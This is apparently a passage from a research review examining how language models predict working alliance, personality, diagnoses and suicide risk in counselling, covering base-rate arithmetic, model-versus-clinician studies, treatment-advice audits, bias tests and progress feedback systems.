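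*Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (Shi, Balazia and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison of interviewers and models. The study analysed 106 free conversations between trained research assistants and 38 patients with depression at a German clinic. After each conversation, the patient rated from 0 to 100 whether they felt better, whether the talk had been helpful and how easy it had been to share personal things. The interviewer estimated the same three things from the patient's point of view. Software converted the transcript into numbers that represent its meaning, and a range of simpler statistical models used these numbers to predict the patient's average rating.

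In the study by Shi and colleagues, the interviewers' estimates correlated more strongly with the patients' ratings (0.37) than the best automatic model's did (0.29). This result does not refute the Chinese one, because the two studies differ in language, patients and technology, and Shi and colleagues had far less data and did not fine-tune a large language model. But it suggests that part of the Chinese tool's lead comes from the question that the people it was compared with were answering.

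Shi and colleagues also report the error of a constant guess, which few studies do. The constant guess missed by 16.1 points on average, the interviewers by 15.7, and the automatic model with the best correlation by 16.7. So the model that ranked the conversations best was less accurate than a constant guess at estimating the rating. Several other models had smaller errors, but their predictions stayed close to the middle of the scale, so a conversation that a patient disliked intensely would tend to get a fairly ordinary score.

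Averaging the interviewer's estimate with one model's prediction gave the most encouraging result, raising the correlation to 0.40 and cutting the average error to 14.2 points. This supports using such a tool alongside human judgement, since the two seem to make partly different mistakes. However, the improvement is small and less certain than the paper's tiny p-values imply. Those p-values come from repeating the analysis 40 times on the same 38 patients. The repetition shows that the result does not depend on random settings in the software, but it cannot show that the result would hold for other patients. Li and colleagues do not report results for combining their tool's prediction with the counsellor's rating. For a tool meant to assist counsellors, that would be a more useful test than comparing the two.

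In the German study, predictions based only on the interviewer's words had a correlation of 0.30 with the patient's experience, compared with 0.19 for predictions based only on the patient's words. The software may therefore be detecting the quality of the interviewing more than the patient's feelings. That could still be useful for training counsellors, but a counsellor who sees "predicted bond" on a screen will probably take it as information about the client.

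### Differences between clients and changes in one client

The 793 Chinese sessions come from only 82 people, about ten sessions each. A correlation across all the sessions therefore mixes the ability to tell satisfied clients from dissatisfied ones with the ability to notice when a client's satisfaction changes. Counsellors mostly need the second, because they already know that some clients are warmer than others and want to know whether something went wrong this week. A tool could reach a correlation of 0.5 with the first ability alone, and Li and colleagues do not report the two separately.

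Abdou, Sahi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs*, analysed messages from 3,727 clients of Talkspace, an online therapy service. They used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to score how far clients stood back from their problems in their writing, and compared the scores with questionnaires on depression and anxiety. Clients who generally wrote with more distance had milder symptoms (standardised coefficient −0.21). Symptoms were also milder when a client wrote with more distance than was usual for them, but this association was much weaker (−0.06).

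The pattern was reversed for the therapists' messages. The model's scores for how strongly each message encouraged the client to step back were more closely related to changes within one course of therapy (−0.16) than to differences between clients (−0.04). A pooled figure therefore cannot show how well a tool tracks a single client over time.

### Two sessions that the alliance predictor misread

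Li and colleagues examined some of the tool's worst errors and published two of them. In both, the client was very dissatisfied but the tool predicted a good score.

In the first case, where the polite client overslept and left early, the tool overestimated the bond by three points. Its explanation cited the fact that the client fell asleep as evidence that the counsellor was patient, whereas Li and colleagues read the same events as signs of weak emotional engagement.

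In the second case, the tool gave too much weight to the client's early praise. It predicted that the client would rate the tasks at 4.0, but the client rated them at 1.0, the lowest possible score.

These explanations of what went wrong are plausible, but they are the researchers' interpretation. Nobody asked the two clients why they gave low ratings. The first client may have been unhappy about something from weeks earlier that does not appear in the transcript, in which case paying more attention to lateness would not have helped.

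Errors this large cannot be very common. With a mean squared error of 0.70, at most about 8% of bond predictions could be wrong by three points, even if all the others were perfect. But these errors affect the clients for whom the tool would be most valuable. A counsellor can usually tell without software that an openly angry client is dissatisfied. It is harder to tell that a polite client is thinking of giving up, and politeness misled the tool.

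### What the written explanations can and cannot tell a counsellor

Human experts rated the faithfulness of the tool's explanations highly, with averages between 4.77 and 4.87 on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the part of the alliance. These ratings do not establish that the explanations show how the tool reached its scores.

The experts judged faithfulness, which Li and colleagues define as how accurately an explanation reflects the dialogue and the client's actual rating. An expert can check an explanation against the dialogue by looking up its quotations, but a genuine quotation may have had no influence on the score. For example, the client who overslept did say "sorry", but we don't know whether the tool would have predicted a lower bond if the client had not.

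The training explanations give two more specific reasons for doubt. GPT-4o received the client's rating first and then searched for passages to support it, and experts edited the result to fit the rating. The tool was therefore trained on examples of how to justify a known score. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the explanations are the experts' inferences, not the clients' own reasons.

The prompt that Li and colleagues published asks the model for its rating on the first line and its explanation on the second. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the rating.

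Including explanations in the training data improved the model's correlations. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the ratings alone, its correlations were 0.45 for goals, 0.45 for tasks and 0.44 for bond, compared with 0.52, 0.50 and 0.46 with explanations. Learning to write reasons seems to have directed the model towards relevant parts of the conversation. However, this overall improvement does not show that the reasons it gives for any particular score are sound.

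A direct test of whether the passages cited in an explanation led to the prediction would be to delete them and run the tool again. If the predicted bond score stays at 4.25 without the "sorry" and the "thanks", those words were not the reason for it. Li and colleagues do not report a test of this kind. Without one, the explanations are best used as a list of passages to reread. A counsellor who rereads the chat might find, for example, that the client thanked them only after a ten-minute delay, which is useful to know whether or not the delay affected the prediction.

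### Comparing counsellors on predicted scores

In the comparison by Li and colleagues that put Counselor B below average, each of the three counsellors had at least 165 sessions. Counselor A scored highest on bond, averaging above 4, and Counselor C scored highest on goals. All these scores are predictions, and the comparison does not check them against ratings from the counsellors' own clients.

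Averages over 165 sessions are more reliable than single scores because random errors largely cancel out, but systematic errors remain. If Counselor B's clients write tersely and the tool scores terse writing as a sign of a weak bond, the average will be wrong however many sessions it includes. The counsellors also saw different clients, some of whom may have been harder to work with. A supervisor could reasonably use the averages to start a conversation with a counsellor, but they are a weak basis for judging staff.

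A similar problem affects the advice that Li and colleagues derive from the tool. In 300 of the 2,236 sessions behind this comparison, annotations recorded what the counsellor did in each message and how the client reacted. Predicted alliance was lower where clients reacted negatively to a counsellor's support, and higher where they reacted positively to a challenge. Li and colleagues take this as evidence about how counsellors build an alliance, but the tool made its predictions from the same conversations. If it gives too much weight to openly positive and negative remarks, as in the second misread session, the same pattern would appear even if the clients had felt differently. Repeating the analysis with the clients' own ratings, where these exist, would show whether the pattern reflects how clients felt.

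### Personality as a second test

Tools that predict personality also have to match the client's own questionnaire answers, and their results vary even more from study to study.

In 2024, Yan and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.58 for their fine-tuned model, but it might have recognised clients from its training data. When they removed names, places and other identifying details from the test sessions, the model's correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.58, a loss of about 8%. Qwen1.5-110B, which they had not trained on these clients, lost about 7%. If the fine-tuned model had been relying on names, it would probably have lost much more than Qwen. It could still have recognised a client's life story, so the result reduces the doubt but does not remove it.

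Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found much weaker results. They gave three models transcripts of interviews with 518 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences, then compared the models' personality estimates with a ten-item questionnaire the adults completed the same day. Across the five traits, the highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and several were close to zero or negative.

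Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues measured personality with ten questions, a cruder measure than the 60 that Yan and colleagues used, and this lowers the correlation that even a perfect tool could reach. They also did no fine-tuning and did not have the models answer as the person interviewed. When Yan and colleagues asked Qwen for the traits directly, they too got a correlation of only 0.17. A general model with a simple instruction probably predicts personality poorly from a conversation. Careful prompting and training probably help, but nobody has yet measured how much they help on entirely new clients.

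When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same interviews, agreement between runs was nevertheless above 0.80 for every trait, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A counsellor will therefore learn almost nothing about whether a tool is right by running it twice. Similarly, Lin found that for depression, the consistency of a rater's answers across questionnaire items had practically no relation to how well the rater ranked people.

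A tool can disagree widely with a questionnaire without having misread the conversation. Two clients accounted for more than three quarters of the sessions in which Qwen's personality estimates were furthest from the questionnaire scores. Both had described themselves as open-minded and agreeable, but in counselling they spoke with hostility about people close to them. Qwen's estimates reflected how they talked in the sessions, which may be quite different from how they are elsewhere. A counsellor might find the difference between the two scores more interesting than either score alone.

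### Newer models, and observers in place of clients

The newest general model that Li and colleagues compared with their tool, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, which makes it old by the standards of late 2026. Without special training, it reached a correlation of 0.49 on tasks, within 0.01 of the fine-tuned tool. A current general model might well do better than the tool, so the finding that a small specialised model beats large general ones needs retesting. The finding that neither kind of model came close to reproducing the clients' ratings may hold for longer, because some of what a client feels never appears in the transcript.

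At first sight, newer models do much better in tests. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated clinicians' communication skills, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the consensus of human raters. It ranked third out of six when compared with the individual human sources of ratings.

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on transcripts of real therapy. Trained students had rated excerpts for the therapist's empathy, the client's openness and emotions, and the rapport between the two, which corresponds to the bond part of the alliance. The models' overall agreement with the students ranged from 0.71 to 0.80. The newer models were clearly better at recognising emotions, but the old and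 cheap GPT-4o-mini was good enough at the rest that Chen and colleagues used it to measure rapport. Its rapport ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the students' ratings.

The difference between this 0.68 and the alliance predictor's 0.46 for bond does not show that models have improved, because the two figures measure agreement with different kinds of rater. The students judged rapport from the same text as the model, while the Chinese clients judged it from their own experience, most of which neither a model nor a student can see. A model can therefore agree more easily with an observer than with a client.

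Chen and colleagues then used the model's scores to analyse 1,573 sessions with 37 clients. When a therapist's message showed empathy or explored a problem, the client's next message tended to be slightly more open. But the rapport score from one session had no relation to how open the client was in the next (a coefficient of −0.003), although the researchers had expected clients to confide more in a therapist they trusted. One explanation they offer is that the model measured rapport as an observer sees it, which is only weakly related to rapport as the client feels it.

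These tools could also perform worse in everyday use than in any of these tests. *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost*, which uses Google's Gemini models for the same task as the alliance predictor, notes that earlier systems typically assume clean transcripts, which many services do not have. Chen and colleagues, whose transcripts came from professional transcribers, checked their tool against students rather than experienced clinicians or patients' outcomes. Until someone makes those comparisons, they recommend it for research and not for clinical guidance.

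## How well models diagnose and predict suicide

A counsellor who sees a flag for suicide risk or a disorder needs to know how often such flags are right. That depends on the tool's accuracy and on the base rate, which is how common the risk or disorder is among the people screened. When the base rate is low, most flags can be wrong even if the tool is accurate.

### The same accuracy at two base rates

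Suppose a service uses a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to screen 10,000 clients for an outcome with a base rate of 0.5%. Fifty clients will have the outcome, and the tool will flag 40 of them and miss 10. It will also wrongly flag 10% of the other 9,950 clients, or 995 people. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct, is therefore only 40 out of 1,035, or about 4%.

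Now suppose that an equally accurate tool looks for a problem that 20% of clients have.

| Among 10,000 clients | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with the problem | 50 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 1,600 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 400 |
| False alarms | 995 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | about 4% | about 67% |

The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

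When the base rate is very low, false positives far outnumber true positives, because even a small false-positive rate applies to almost everyone. At a base rate of 0.5%, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.6%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half its flags to be correct.

A positive predictive value of 4% can be useful, because a flagged client is almost eight times as likely to have the outcome as the average client. Whether it is accurate enough depends on what the flag leads to. If the flag only prompts the counsellor to ask one more question, about 25 unnecessary questions for each useful one may be acceptable. The same ratio is not acceptable if the flag leads to a hospital admission.

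In the first example, about 1 in 900 unflagged clients has the outcome, but this rate is low partly because only 1 in 200 of all clients has it. In the second example, about 1 in 19 unflagged clients has the problem, so a counsellor who took the absence of a flag as an all-clear would overlook 400 people who have it.

### Suicide prediction before language models

Researchers had tried to predict suicide for decades before language models existed. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), by Franklin and colleagues, combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. These contained 3,428 estimates of how strongly factors such as diagnoses, personality, earlier attempts and biological markers were linked to later suicidal thoughts or behaviour. According to *Suicide risk assessment* (2026), by Teismann, Janssen and Heering, prediction had not improved in those 50 years, and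 any single factor did only marginally better than chance.

Teismann and colleagues point out that no clinician relies on a single factor, so they also describe two reviews that come closer to clinical practice. Large and colleagues pooled 37 studies that combined at least two pieces of information to identify high-risk psychiatric patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. The high-risk label was therefore informative, but about 95% of the patients who received it did not die by suicide, and 44% of all the patients who died by suicide had not received it.

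Woodford and colleagues studied clinicians' judgements about which patients would harm themselves after leaving hospital. Clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they rated as high-risk did not harm themselves. Clinicians, the usual comparison for a model, are therefore also poor at this task.

The statistical tools that Belsher and colleagues reviewed in 2019 were poor at predicting suicide. Most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less for death by suicide, according to the summary in *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*.

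Most of this research covers months or years, but a counsellor usually wants to know the risk tonight or this week. The base rate is even lower over such a short period. Teismann and colleagues calculated the effect for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, a group at unusually high risk. They used the sensitivity (56%) and specificity (79%) from Large and colleagues' review.

| Period after discharge | Share who die by suicide | False alarms per correct prediction |
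|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48% | about 77 |
| 3 months | 0.28% | about 135 |
| 1 month | 0.17% | about 220 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | about 660 |
| 1 day | 0.008% | about 4,600 |

These figures come from a model calculation that assumes sensitivity and specificity stay the same however short the period is. That may be too pessimistic, because someone in an acute crisis could be easier to recognise on the day than five years earlier. But better accuracy helps little when suicide is this rare. Teismann and colleagues quote an example from Bryan in which a questionnaire with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity is used to screen the whole population of the United States. With 13 suicides per 100,000 people, only 1.3% of its positive results would be right.

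Transcripts may also contain no evidence of suicide risk for a tool to detect. About 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell anyone, and in two surveys 11% and 17% of people who had attempted suicide said they had had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. Suicidal thoughts also rise and fall quickly, so a correct assessment of a session may be out of date two days later.

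Even a clear disclosure of suicidal thoughts predicts suicide less well than most people would expect. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* cites an analysis of patients with mood disorders in which the odds of suicide were 1.49 times as high for those with suicidal thoughts as for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. A disclosure still needs a response because the client is suffering now.

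Teismann and colleagues report that the English guideline on self-harm from NICE, which advises the country's health service on treatment, tells clinicians not to sort people into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. The advice also applies to a language model that labels clients this way, because much of the problem is that the outcome is rare, whoever or whatever does the sorting.

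Teismann and colleagues want clinicians to keep talking to clients about suicide, but for reasons other than prediction. Clinicians can learn what is driving the crisis, what the client needs in order to feel safer, and how severe the current suicidal thoughts are, including how often they come, whether there is a plan and how close the client is to acting. A transcript tool could help by pointing out, for example, that a client mentioned saving up tablets, which the counsellor can check and ask about. This is a more realistic job for the tool than estimating the probability that the client will die. Teismann and colleagues also accept that statistical prediction may help health systems decide where to put resources, since a group can have a raised rate of suicide even when nobody can tell which of its members are in danger.

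### What tests of language models on suicide risk measure

Most published tests of language models on suicide risk measure agreement with a human judgement of the person's current risk, rather than whether the model can predict what happens to the person afterwards.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) is a particularly detailed test of agreement between a language model and human experts. It used chats from 100 girls and young women aged 14 or over who had contacted krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to age 25. Four psychologically trained counsellors from the service's suicide-prevention unit read each person's complete chat history and marked which of 16 risk factors were present, such as hopelessness, a suicide plan or an earlier attempt. Five of the factors count triple, and the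 total places a person in one of four risk levels. The sample included 25 people from each level.

The model, Mixtral-8x7B, then filled in the same scale. Thomas and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt and had the model answer every question 30 times for each prompt and randomness setting. With only the question in the prompt and the least random setting, the model's sensitivity for the highest risk level was 6%. With worked examples in the prompt, sensitivity rose to 31% and specificity was 92%. Only 25 people were at that risk level, so the true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 53%.

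The prompt without examples also gave the most consistent answers. For the highest risk level, the model's answers were identical across 30 runs, but they missed almost everyone at that level. Human raters were less consistent, with an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The model did well on concrete facts and was almost always right about whether someone heard voices. It was much less reliable about social withdrawal, even though the human raters agreed closely on it. Some errors were failures of simple logic. One output included the person's confirmation of a suicide plan, followed by the conclusion that there was no explicit sign of current suicidal thoughts.

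The way Thomas and colleagues set up the software may explain part of this. For each question, a search program passed the model only the five most relevant excerpts from the chat. People at the highest risk level had written a median of 370 messages, so a decisive sentence could easily have been outside those excerpts. Mixtral-8x7B is also several generations old as of late 2026. Current models can process far longer texts and would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

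The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common high risk is among a service's clients. Thomas and colleagues made the highest risk level a quarter of their sample, so a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 92% imply that about 56% of the flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 17% would be correct in a service where 5% of clients were at that level.

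Language models have done better in other comparisons. In one study cited by Thomas and colleagues, GPT-4 and clinicians tried to predict suicide plans. GPT-4 found 62% of the cases and the clinicians found 53%, but GPT-4 raised more false alarms, with 60% of its positive predictions correct compared with 70% of the clinicians'. Thomas and colleagues also cite Levkovich and Omar's review of 29 studies, which found that language models, including older and smaller kinds, frequently outperformed mental health professionals at early detection and prediction.

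Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, used a different standard, the judgement of people who had been at risk. They surveyed 180 people about a past experience of suicidality or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse, and turned the answers into short case descriptions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet identified the type of risk with high accuracy. Their severity ratings agreed substantially with the participants' own, though suicidality was harder to assess than the other two risks. The study excluded anyone who was currently at risk, and all its participants had survived, so it cannot show how well the models would assess the people for whom a correct answer matters most.

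Models may perform worse as the danger rises. *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* (Cheng, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 Chinese students that compared a counselling chatbot with standard written information about mental health. The chatbot improved the recognition of risk in general, but did less well with crisis-level disclosures.

Thomas, Vowels and Cheng did not follow people to find out who later attempted suicide. That would take a very large study, because at a base rate of 0.5%, a sample of 10,000 clients would contain about 50 cases, and a sample of 100 would probably contain none. Without such studies, high agreement with experts could easily mislead a service. In the review by Woodford and colleagues, clinicians' predictions missed 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves, and a model that reproduced those predictions perfectly would miss the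 same people.

### A model that conducts the interview

Diagnosis looks more promising than suicide prediction. Disorders such as depression are common among people who seek help, so a positive result is more likely to be correct, and the symptoms are present at the time of the assessment. But psychiatrists depend mainly on the interview, so poor questions limit how accurate a diagnosis can be. In general medicine, where models have outperformed physicians on written cases, doctors can also use a physical examination and laboratory tests.

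In October 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported an attempt to train a model to conduct this interview (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*). The team started with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Another model wrote 48,243 fictional patient histories, and a third played the patients. These simulated patients could play down their symptoms, exaggerate or hold things back, and they became more open or more guarded depending on how the interviewer treated them. At the end of each interview, the interviewing model ranked possible diagnoses and proposed a treatment plan. An automatic grader scored the whole interview, and the training adjusted the interviewing model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, a method called reinforcement learning.

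Schmidgall and colleagues then tested the trained model with 32 psychiatrists, who played patients in 60 scenarios by text chat. In each scenario, the same psychiatrist talked once to the trained model and once to the original one, which had the same detailed instructions. The psychiatrists revealed certain facts only if the model had built enough trust or asked the right question. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts. Neither group knew which model was which.

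| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Good communication practices followed | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| List of possible diagnoses rated appropriate | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Treatment plan both comprehensive and appropriate | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Inappropriate treatment recommended | 20.0% | 11.7% |

The trained model received the higher overall rating in 46 of the 60 scenarios. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that.

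This is good evidence that the training worked, but it does not show how the model compares with a clinician, because no clinician conducted any of the interviews. The closest thing to an absolute standard is the grading scale, on which 3 means satisfactory and 4 favourable. On that scale, the trained model's average clinical skill was barely satisfactory, and its treatment plan fell short in more than half of the interviews.

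The original model was also a weak baseline. Its typical interview had only 8 turns, hardly enough for a psychiatric history, while the trained model's had 60. The largest gains were in areas such as past illnesses and physical symptoms, which a longer interview naturally covers more fully. Length does not seem to explain all of the improvement, since the scenarios with the biggest difference in length did not clearly show the biggest gains. Still, it would be useful to know how well the original model would have done if it had been made to continue its interviews for longer.

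The study is also limited as evidence about counselling because psychiatrists played the patients, and they may describe symptoms in a more orderly way than real patients do. Nor could the study determine whether the training improved the working alliance. The psychiatrists marked the alliance questionnaire as not applicable after 42% of the interviews. In the 21 scenarios with usable answers for both models, the average scores were almost the same, at 2.45 and 2.48.

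### Questions that nobody asked

Schmidgall and colleagues also tested both models in 256 simulated interviews with patients designed to provoke dangerous mistakes. Some patients hid a crisis behind a harmless complaint, and others pressed for a drug that would have been unsafe for them. The trained model recommended an unsafe treatment in 0.8% of these interviews, down from 6.2% for the original model. Under-triage, which means failing to send someone in acute danger to urgent care, was much more common. The trained model made this mistake in 33 of the 256 interviews (12.9%), down from 30.5% for the original.

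The 12.9% figure shows that a serious weakness remains, but not how often the model would overlook a suicidal client in practice. The cases were unusually difficult, one model played the patients, and another graded the results. Schmidgall and colleagues compared simulated tests with the tests on psychiatrists. Both showed that the trained model was better, but the standardised improvement was about three times as large in the simulation. The simulated tests also did not help identify the scenarios in which the training had made the most difference.

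Many developers add an output filter, a program that checks a model's text before anyone receives it. These filters are better at catching harmful statements than harmful omissions. If a model recommends a drug that is dangerous in combination with the patient's other medicines, the filter can block the reply because the drug's name is in the text. But suppose a patient complains of poor sleep and mentions having a lot of painkillers left over from an operation, and the model replies with sensible advice about regular bedtimes. The filter lets the reply through because every sentence is harmless, even though the model should have asked whether the patient had thought about overdosing on the painkillers.

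In another set of 127 simulated interviews, the most common fault was leaving out questions. The original model omitted at least one critical question in 96.9% of them and the trained model in 60.6%. Most of these omissions left gaps in the patient's history that posed no immediate danger but could still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Schmidgall and colleagues suggest checking the interview as it happens. A checklist could keep the model from ending the conversation before it has covered the essential topics, a second program could look for warning signs that the model has not followed up, and a clinician could verify the result. The clinician's check is weaker if they see only a summary of the answers, because the summary does not show which questions the model left out. A list of the topics that never came up would be more useful than a summary.

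The same applies to a tool that reads transcripts of a counsellor's own sessions. If the counsellor never asked about suicide, the tool has no answer to assess, and a low risk score may only reflect the missing question. A note that suicide did not come up would be more useful to the counsellor than the score.

### Advice that changes with who is asking

Once a model has a diagnosis, its treatment advice also depends on how someone asks for it. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) audited 41 models from eight developers. It used 19 short case descriptions, each written in three versions: a clinician's notes about a patient, a relative's account of a loved one, and the person's own account. Each description ended with one of five questions, asking for general recommendations or about medication, therapy, medical procedures or apps. The audit had no answer key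 because experts often disagree about the right treatment, so the 35,055 answers it collected show how the models' advice varied, but not how often it was correct.

The models' answers to clinicians, relatives and patients differed most when the question was general. For binge-eating disorder, the models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for the condition in the United States, in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. When the question was specifically about medication, the rates were much closer, at 91%, 83% and 79%. The models evidently had the information in every case but gave it mainly to clinicians unless the question was about medication.

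Clinicians also received more detail and fewer warnings. The models advised consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to relatives and patients. Among answers about obsessive-compulsive disorder that mentioned adding an antipsychotic drug, 80 of 211 answers to clinicians gave a dose, compared with 4 of 82 answers to everyone else.

The models may have adapted to the asker's role, but the audit cannot separate this from the effect of naming the diagnosis. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder. The relative's version named it in six and the patient's version in seven, and the rest described symptoms in everyday words. A model might leave out a drug when answering a patient because the asker is a patient, or because the question identifies the disorder less clearly. Testing versions in which patients give their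 diagnosis and clinicians describe only symptoms would help separate these explanations.

A counsellor who types "binge-eating disorder" in the style of clinical notes will probably get a confident answer that takes the diagnosis as given. If the diagnosis is wrong, good advice for binge-eating disorder could harm the client. Loss of control over eating is not unique to that disorder, and the models rated lisdexamfetamine as a poor choice for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder, where it carries significant risks. The audit did not test whether the models would detect a wrong diagnosis.

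The type of question can also lead a model to suggest treatments it otherwise would not. Asked about procedures for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models recommended deep brain stimulation, which involves surgery, in 95% of answers, compared with 13% of answers to the general question. When Flathers and colleagues asked 29 of the models to rate it as a first choice, the models gave it −1.8 on a scale from −3 to +3. Most of the answers recommended it only for patients whom other treatments had not helped, but a hurried reader might remember only the recommendation.

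The models recommended fewer treatments or resources when little treatment was called for. In answer to the general question, they recommended an average of 1.6 for a person under ordinary stress and 5.0 for someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier, compared with 11.8 across all the cases.

### Trauma, gender and disability

A model may also give different answers about people with the same symptoms. The direction and size of these biases vary widely between tests, and in some tests professionals are more biased than the models.

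Mental health professionals sometimes give too much weight to a traumatic event and diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) when the client's symptoms have another cause. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) tested for this error with descriptions of people who had either obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or a substance use disorder. In some versions, the person had also been in a serious car accident or been sexually assaulted, but only after the symptoms began, and nothing in the description justified a diagnosis of PTSD. The study compared the answers of 232 mental health professionals with those of four models, each queried repeatedly in January 2025.

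| Share who chose correctly | Professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OCD diagnosis, after an accident | 64% | 100% |
| OCD diagnosis, after a sexual assault | 46% | 91% |
| Substance use diagnosis, after an accident | 93% | 100% |
| Substance use diagnosis, after a sexual assault | 84% | 99% |
| Substance use treatment, after a sexual assault | 38% | 99% |

The models did better in every row, but their results are averages over ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3, and Llama 3 made all the mistakes. For OCD after a sexual assault, it chose the right diagnosis only 62.5% of the time. A tool built on Llama 3 would have been much more biased than one built on any of the other three.

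The form of the answer also mattered. When Wislocki and colleagues asked how likely each diagnosis was on a scale from 1 to 7, the models rated PTSD at about 1 for the person with OCD and no trauma, and at 5.65 if the person had been sexually assaulted. Professionals gave a similar rating after an assault, 5.78. So a tool that names a single diagnosis could appear unbiased, while the same tool set to show a probability for each disorder would put PTSD near the top of the list without good reason.

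The comparison also favours the models because the descriptions were short, contained everything needed for the right answer, and came with a list of options. Finding that information in a conversation is a separate skill, in which Schmidgall and colleagues found large gaps.

The evidence on gender and sexual orientation is weaker. Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, wrote four versions of each of 30 published descriptions of patients with anorexia or bulimia, making the patient a man or a woman who lived with a male or a female partner. GPT-4 then filled in two questionnaires about each patient. It rated men's mental quality of life lower than women's (12.8 against 15.1), a difference that no research on real patients supports. It gave men and women almost identical scores for the severity of the eating disorder,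 and sexual orientation made no detectable difference to either measure.

The gender difference could be due to chance. Only one of the six tests that Schnepper and colleagues report was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If there were no bias, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The reassuring results are also uncertain, because the severity scores averaged about 5.6 on a scale with a maximum of 6, which left little room for any group to score higher than another. The study included no clinicians, so it cannot show whether they would have been more or less biased than GPT-4.

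Bias is harder to define when professionals disagree about the right answer. In Poland, official boards decide whether a person with a disability needs constant or long-term care, which can give a family access to important benefits. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged fictional cases of autism, ADHD and dyslexia. On average, the psychologists decided that the person needed such care 5.35 times, the physicians 3.67 times and the models 3.57 times.

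The physicians and psychologists had rated the people's abilities similarly but disagreed about what the law means by "basic life needs". Most physicians took the term to mean physical tasks such as eating, washing and getting dressed, while most psychologists also included emotional and social needs and communication. Most of the models used the physicians' definition. Neither definition is factually wrong, but the choice between them could decide the outcome for an autistic client who can dress and cook but cannot cope with other people. A counsellor who wants a second opinion to balance the medical view would probably not get one from these models.

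The models also scored much higher than the experts on a self-report questionnaire about willingness to admit being wrong (41 out of 45, against 29). Yet in both groups, decisions about care had no significant relationship to ratings of how well the person functioned, and higher questionnaire scores were not associated with greater consistency. With only 35 experts and seven models, the study may have been too small to detect a modest relationship, but its results give counsellors no reason to trust a model's judgement more because it is cautiously worded.

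## Whether predictions help counsellors help their clients

A prediction tool that is often wrong could still help a client if it led the counsellor to look into a problem they had overlooked. Therapists do overlook serious problems. When Hannan and colleagues asked therapists which of their 550 patients were likely to get worse, the therapists named 3. By the end of therapy, 40 had got worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) cites this study as evidence that therapists are too optimistic about their patients. The case for prediction tools is that better information could correct this optimism in time to change the outcome.

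Researchers have tested that idea for more than twenty years with a simpler technology called progress feedback, which gives therapists regular reports on how each client is doing.

### How progress feedback works

In most systems, the client fills in a short questionnaire about symptoms and daily life at every session. Software adds up the answers and shows the therapist the score, usually as a graph. More advanced systems also use earlier clients' records to plot an expected recovery curve with a boundary around it. If a client's symptoms are so much worse than expected that the score crosses the boundary, the system marks the client as "not on track" and alerts the therapist.

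Some systems then help the therapist find out what is wrong. They give the client a second questionnaire about possible obstacles, such as low motivation, trouble at home or a poor working alliance, and offer the therapist advice or exercises for each. Researchers call these additions clinical support tools. The therapist decides how to respond, and may discuss the score with the client, change the approach or carry on as before.

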